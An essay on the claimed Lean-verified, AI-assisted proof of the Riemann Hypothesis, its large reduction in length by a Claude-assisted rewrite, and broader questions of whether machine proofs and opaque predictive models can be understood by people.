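At first, the Riemann proof seemed to have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), even Alpöge couldn't explain the proof from beginning to end three days after its release.

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two editions of a rewrite they had produced with Claude.

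| Version | Total lines |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million |
| Original after volunteers had trimmed it, 26 November | 13.7 million |
| Readable rewrite | 478,000, of which about 300,000 are code |
| Compact rewrite | 113,000, of which about 76,000 are code |

The mathematician Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the compact rewrite of the 17-million-line proof proves the same five theorems and passes every check. The rewrite is about 150 times shorter, so most of the original lines can't have been essential.

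Much of the original's length came from background. The final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Number theorists already know some of these theories and can look up the others.

Formal proofs also spell out steps that people skip. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) cite Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. A few hundred printed pages, which a specialist can read, became roughly half a million lines of formal proof and then hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At 1,000 steps an hour, the pace Yu and Jia assume, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read 500 million steps.

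Some of the length was waste. *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's complaint that Claude sometimes took long detours through useless deductions. A written version ran to about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge thought would turn out to be unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had announced more than 250,000 pages and later admitted that this was a joke.

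Converting lines into pages doesn't help much either. Jay estimated that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages by scaling down the 250,000 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. miho's Czech news item, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, reports that two AI-assisted accounts in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. People have not fully reviewed either account. Even the longer one is much shorter than the classification of the finite simple groups, which takes up around 10,000 pages.

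A longer version of a proof can be easier to read. The readable edition of the claimed Riemann Hypothesis proof has about four times as much code as the compact one, plus explanations and a reader's guide. How much a reader has to learn probably matters more than length. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, so even a well-written account could take an expert a long time to understand.

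The rewrite also shows how hard it is to tell when a proof is as short as it can be. Jay reports that deleting unused code would have removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Volunteers who kept going had cut about a fifth by 26 November. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that crossed the old boundaries between files, and then condensed the result. They also replaced some arguments. Progress then stalled again. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted more than 2,000 further changes that left the readable edition at about 480,000 lines. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger change. That is plausible, because small deletions had also stalled before the rewrite.

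### When the proof is a search

Some computer proofs are less likely to have a good explanation. Suppose someone colours the whole numbers from 1 upwards red or blue, without letting two numbers and their sum all share a colour. A number may also be added to itself. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. That makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So two colours work only up to 4. With five colours the limit is 160, and Yu and Jia report that the proof certificate takes up 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes.

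In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a similar question about Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of two numbers add up to the square of the third. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no triple is all one colour, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, so the program had to rule out huge groups of colourings at once. The proof certificate takes up about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia note that a computing cluster needs about two days to check it.

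People can learn exactly how this search works, as they can with the four-colour proof. The certificate contains few ideas for its size, because a much shorter program can regenerate it. But nobody can learn from it why the limit is 7,825 and not, say, 9,000. There may be no reason except that the possibilities run out there. A better explanation might show why two colours must eventually fail, but still leave the exact number to a computer.

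The Riemann proof is more promising than the Pythagorean certificate, which doesn't answer even the same question for three colours. According to miho, Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof's method to some related functions on 29 November. The extension assumes three results from earlier work, and people still have to check that these match the published theorems. But an argument that works in new cases probably contains ideas that people could learn.

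### What people expect to happen

Bessis expects formal mathematics to develop in two layers. One would be intelligible and resemble Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users maintain. The other would consist of results known to be correct through proofs that no one has understood. A result can move from the second layer towards the first, and the Riemann proof has already gone some way. But that proof attracted hundreds of volunteers and a team at Anthropic. Most machine proofs won't get that much attention, and many could remain unintelligible just because nobody spends the time on them.

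Yu and Jia want to prevent this by requiring every proof to have a version that its readers can manage. In slightly simplified form, for every reader *a* and every proof *P* there must be a version *P*′ that *a* accepts, with

cost(*P*′) ≤ *β*(*a*) and *D*(*P*, *P*′) ≤ *δ*(*a*)

Here *β*(*a*) is the time or effort the reader can spend, *D* measures how much meaning the shorter version loses, and *δ*(*a*) is the greatest loss the reader will tolerate. A "reader" can also be a computer program.

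The difficulty is in *D*. The statement of the theorem is enough for a reader who tolerates a large enough loss, but for a reader who tolerates none, the Pythagorean proof may have no acceptable version shorter than its 200 terabytes. Yu and Jia accept that there is no standard way to measure the loss. They suggest replacing omitted parts with cryptographic hashes, short codes that would reveal any change to the missing text. Readers could use a hash to confirm that they are getting part of the proof that passed the checks, but they couldn't learn from it what the omitted part contains.

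They also concede that some proofs may have no version that is both readable and faithful enough. Mathematics would then divide into parts that people can understand and parts they can't, much as Bessis expects. The proposal would work better as a rule for publishing than as an axiom. For example, a journal could ask for a version that an expert can read in 100 hours, with a list of what that version leaves out.

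The mathematician Daniel Litt is more optimistic. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes his imaginary library, where superintelligent AI has already written every possible proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be delighted and get straight to work, even though they could add no new proofs, because their job is to understand things.

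This is a good answer to the fear that mathematicians would have nothing to do. If a theorem has a short proof, the library contains it, and mathematicians would still have to find it and learn from it. But for some theorems, every proof in the library would be too long to follow, and readers could at best understand special cases or related results. Real AI systems also produce much besides readable proofs. Litt says they wrote "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" in the first round of the First Proof test.

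*Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, by contrast, argues that AI will push mathematics so far that nobody could reach the frontier in a lifetime of study. It adds that nobody would need to, because AI systems would use the new mathematics themselves, and companies that waited for people to understand it would lose to competitors that didn't wait.

The route to the frontier can shorten more than the first half of this argument implies. Students can now learn Tartaglia's once-secret method for solving cubic equations without repeating the work of finding it. Explanations might still fall behind if machines make discoveries very quickly. The second half is about whether anyone will pay for understanding, rather than whether it is possible. This is a more serious challenge to Litt, whose mathematicians would have plenty to read but would need someone to fund them.

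Others expect capable machines to simplify their results until only the limits of human learning keep people from understanding them. Alpöge expects the Riemann argument to become much simpler. The rewrite is the best evidence for this view, since Claude wrote all of its code and documentation under human direction. If simplifying keeps getting easier, Bessis's unintelligible layer could become much smaller.

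Even so, it is fairly easy to tell when a rewrite has succeeded, because a computer can count lines and check proofs. Finding out whether people have understood takes longer, because a machine would have to test its explanations on them to learn where the cognitive window ends for a given audience. No mathematician had read the rewrite through when Sernau released it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas, because they work at "biological speeds". He wrote that before the rewrite, but shorter code doesn't make people learn faster. This view is the most plausible of the five for proofs built from reusable ideas. It is of little use for the Pythagorean proof, which may already be as simple as it can be.

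### Accurate predictions without a compact theory

In science, a machine's result is often a model that predicts accurately. It has no proof to shorten, and there may be no compact theory behind its predictions.

A compact theory may not exist, and counting the possible rules shows why. Suppose doctors record 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient. A rule has to predict "ill" or "well" for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. That allows 2^1,048,576 rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are only about 10^2000 texts of up to 1,000 characters, so almost none of the rules has a description that short.

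Science succeeds because many patterns in nature have short descriptions, and real diseases aren't rules picked at random. A neural network that predicts well on new patients has also found some regularity, but its description of that regularity may run to billions of numbers. There could be many patterns whose descriptions are short enough for a machine to use but too long for a person to learn.

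The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can gain understanding from an opaque model. In her view, the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's complexity. For example, one network classifies skin cancers from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease, so the link is fairly strong. Another network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers suggested a biological explanation, but there was little evidence that the network relied on biological traits rather than, for example, grooming. Sullivan concludes that the second network provides much less understanding, although both are opaque.

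This advice is useful to scientists, who can often gather more evidence about the world even when they can't simplify the model, as the retina researchers did by measuring eyes. But a strong link gives a rather general understanding. It can justify the belief that appearance carries information about skin cancer, but a doctor still couldn't say which change in a mole would alter the diagnosis. For that, someone has to find out which features matter, and there may be too many of them, combined in too many ways, for a person to learn.

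### What to accept instead

When no full explanation is available, a certificate is enough for someone who only needs to rely on a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets a good standard. Experts vetted the formal statement, dozens of people compiled the files, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because, as Aaronson points out, past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. As of 20 November, he knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had to be retracted, while several without one had failed. The nearest equivalent for a predictive model is a record of success on new cases, which is weaker because it may stop applying when conditions change.

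People can also ask specific questions about a result. A mathematician might ask which earlier theorems the Riemann proof relies on, and check the answer in the code. With a proof by search, someone can change a condition, for example by leaving out all multiples of 5, and run the program again. That can show what would change without explaining why. Users of a predictive model can change one fact about a patient, as in the test with the kidney results. But if the predicted risk falls when they enter a certain drug, that doesn't necessarily mean the drug would help the patient.

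Someone who wants to understand more than that can ask for a simplified account with its error stated. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the proof in three short parts. In plainer terms, the proof studies how far certain sums over the primes up to *y* stray from their expected values. Each relevant zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference, and a zero with real part *r* adds a wave that grows like *y*^*r*. The hard part is proving that suitable combinations of these sums stay below a bound only slightly higher than *y*^0.5 over long stretches of *y*. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually break a bound of *y*^0.55, since at *y* = 10²⁰, *y*^0.6 is already ten times *y*^0.55. So no zero can have a real part above 1/2. The relevant zeros come in pairs, one on each side of 1/2, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

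A reader of this outline can explain what rules out a stray zero but not why the ceiling holds. The outline's source identifies that estimate as the difficult part and marks which steps have separate machine checks. Two other accounts also show readers what they would still have to learn. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered assumptions and doesn't fully prove any of them. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a shorter derivation and states in the summary that it leaves out one of the necessary bounds.

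When a simple rule is used to explain a predictive model, its error can be measured. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model correctly predicts whether patients will return to hospital 92 per cent of the time, and a rule with three factors is right 86 per cent of the time. Researchers should test the rule on new patients and report both its average accuracy and where it fails. If patients under 30 are a tenth of the total and the rule is right for only 60 per cent of them, it is right for about 89 per cent of everyone else. A nurse could then learn the rule, use it for patients 30 and over, and consult the full model for younger ones.
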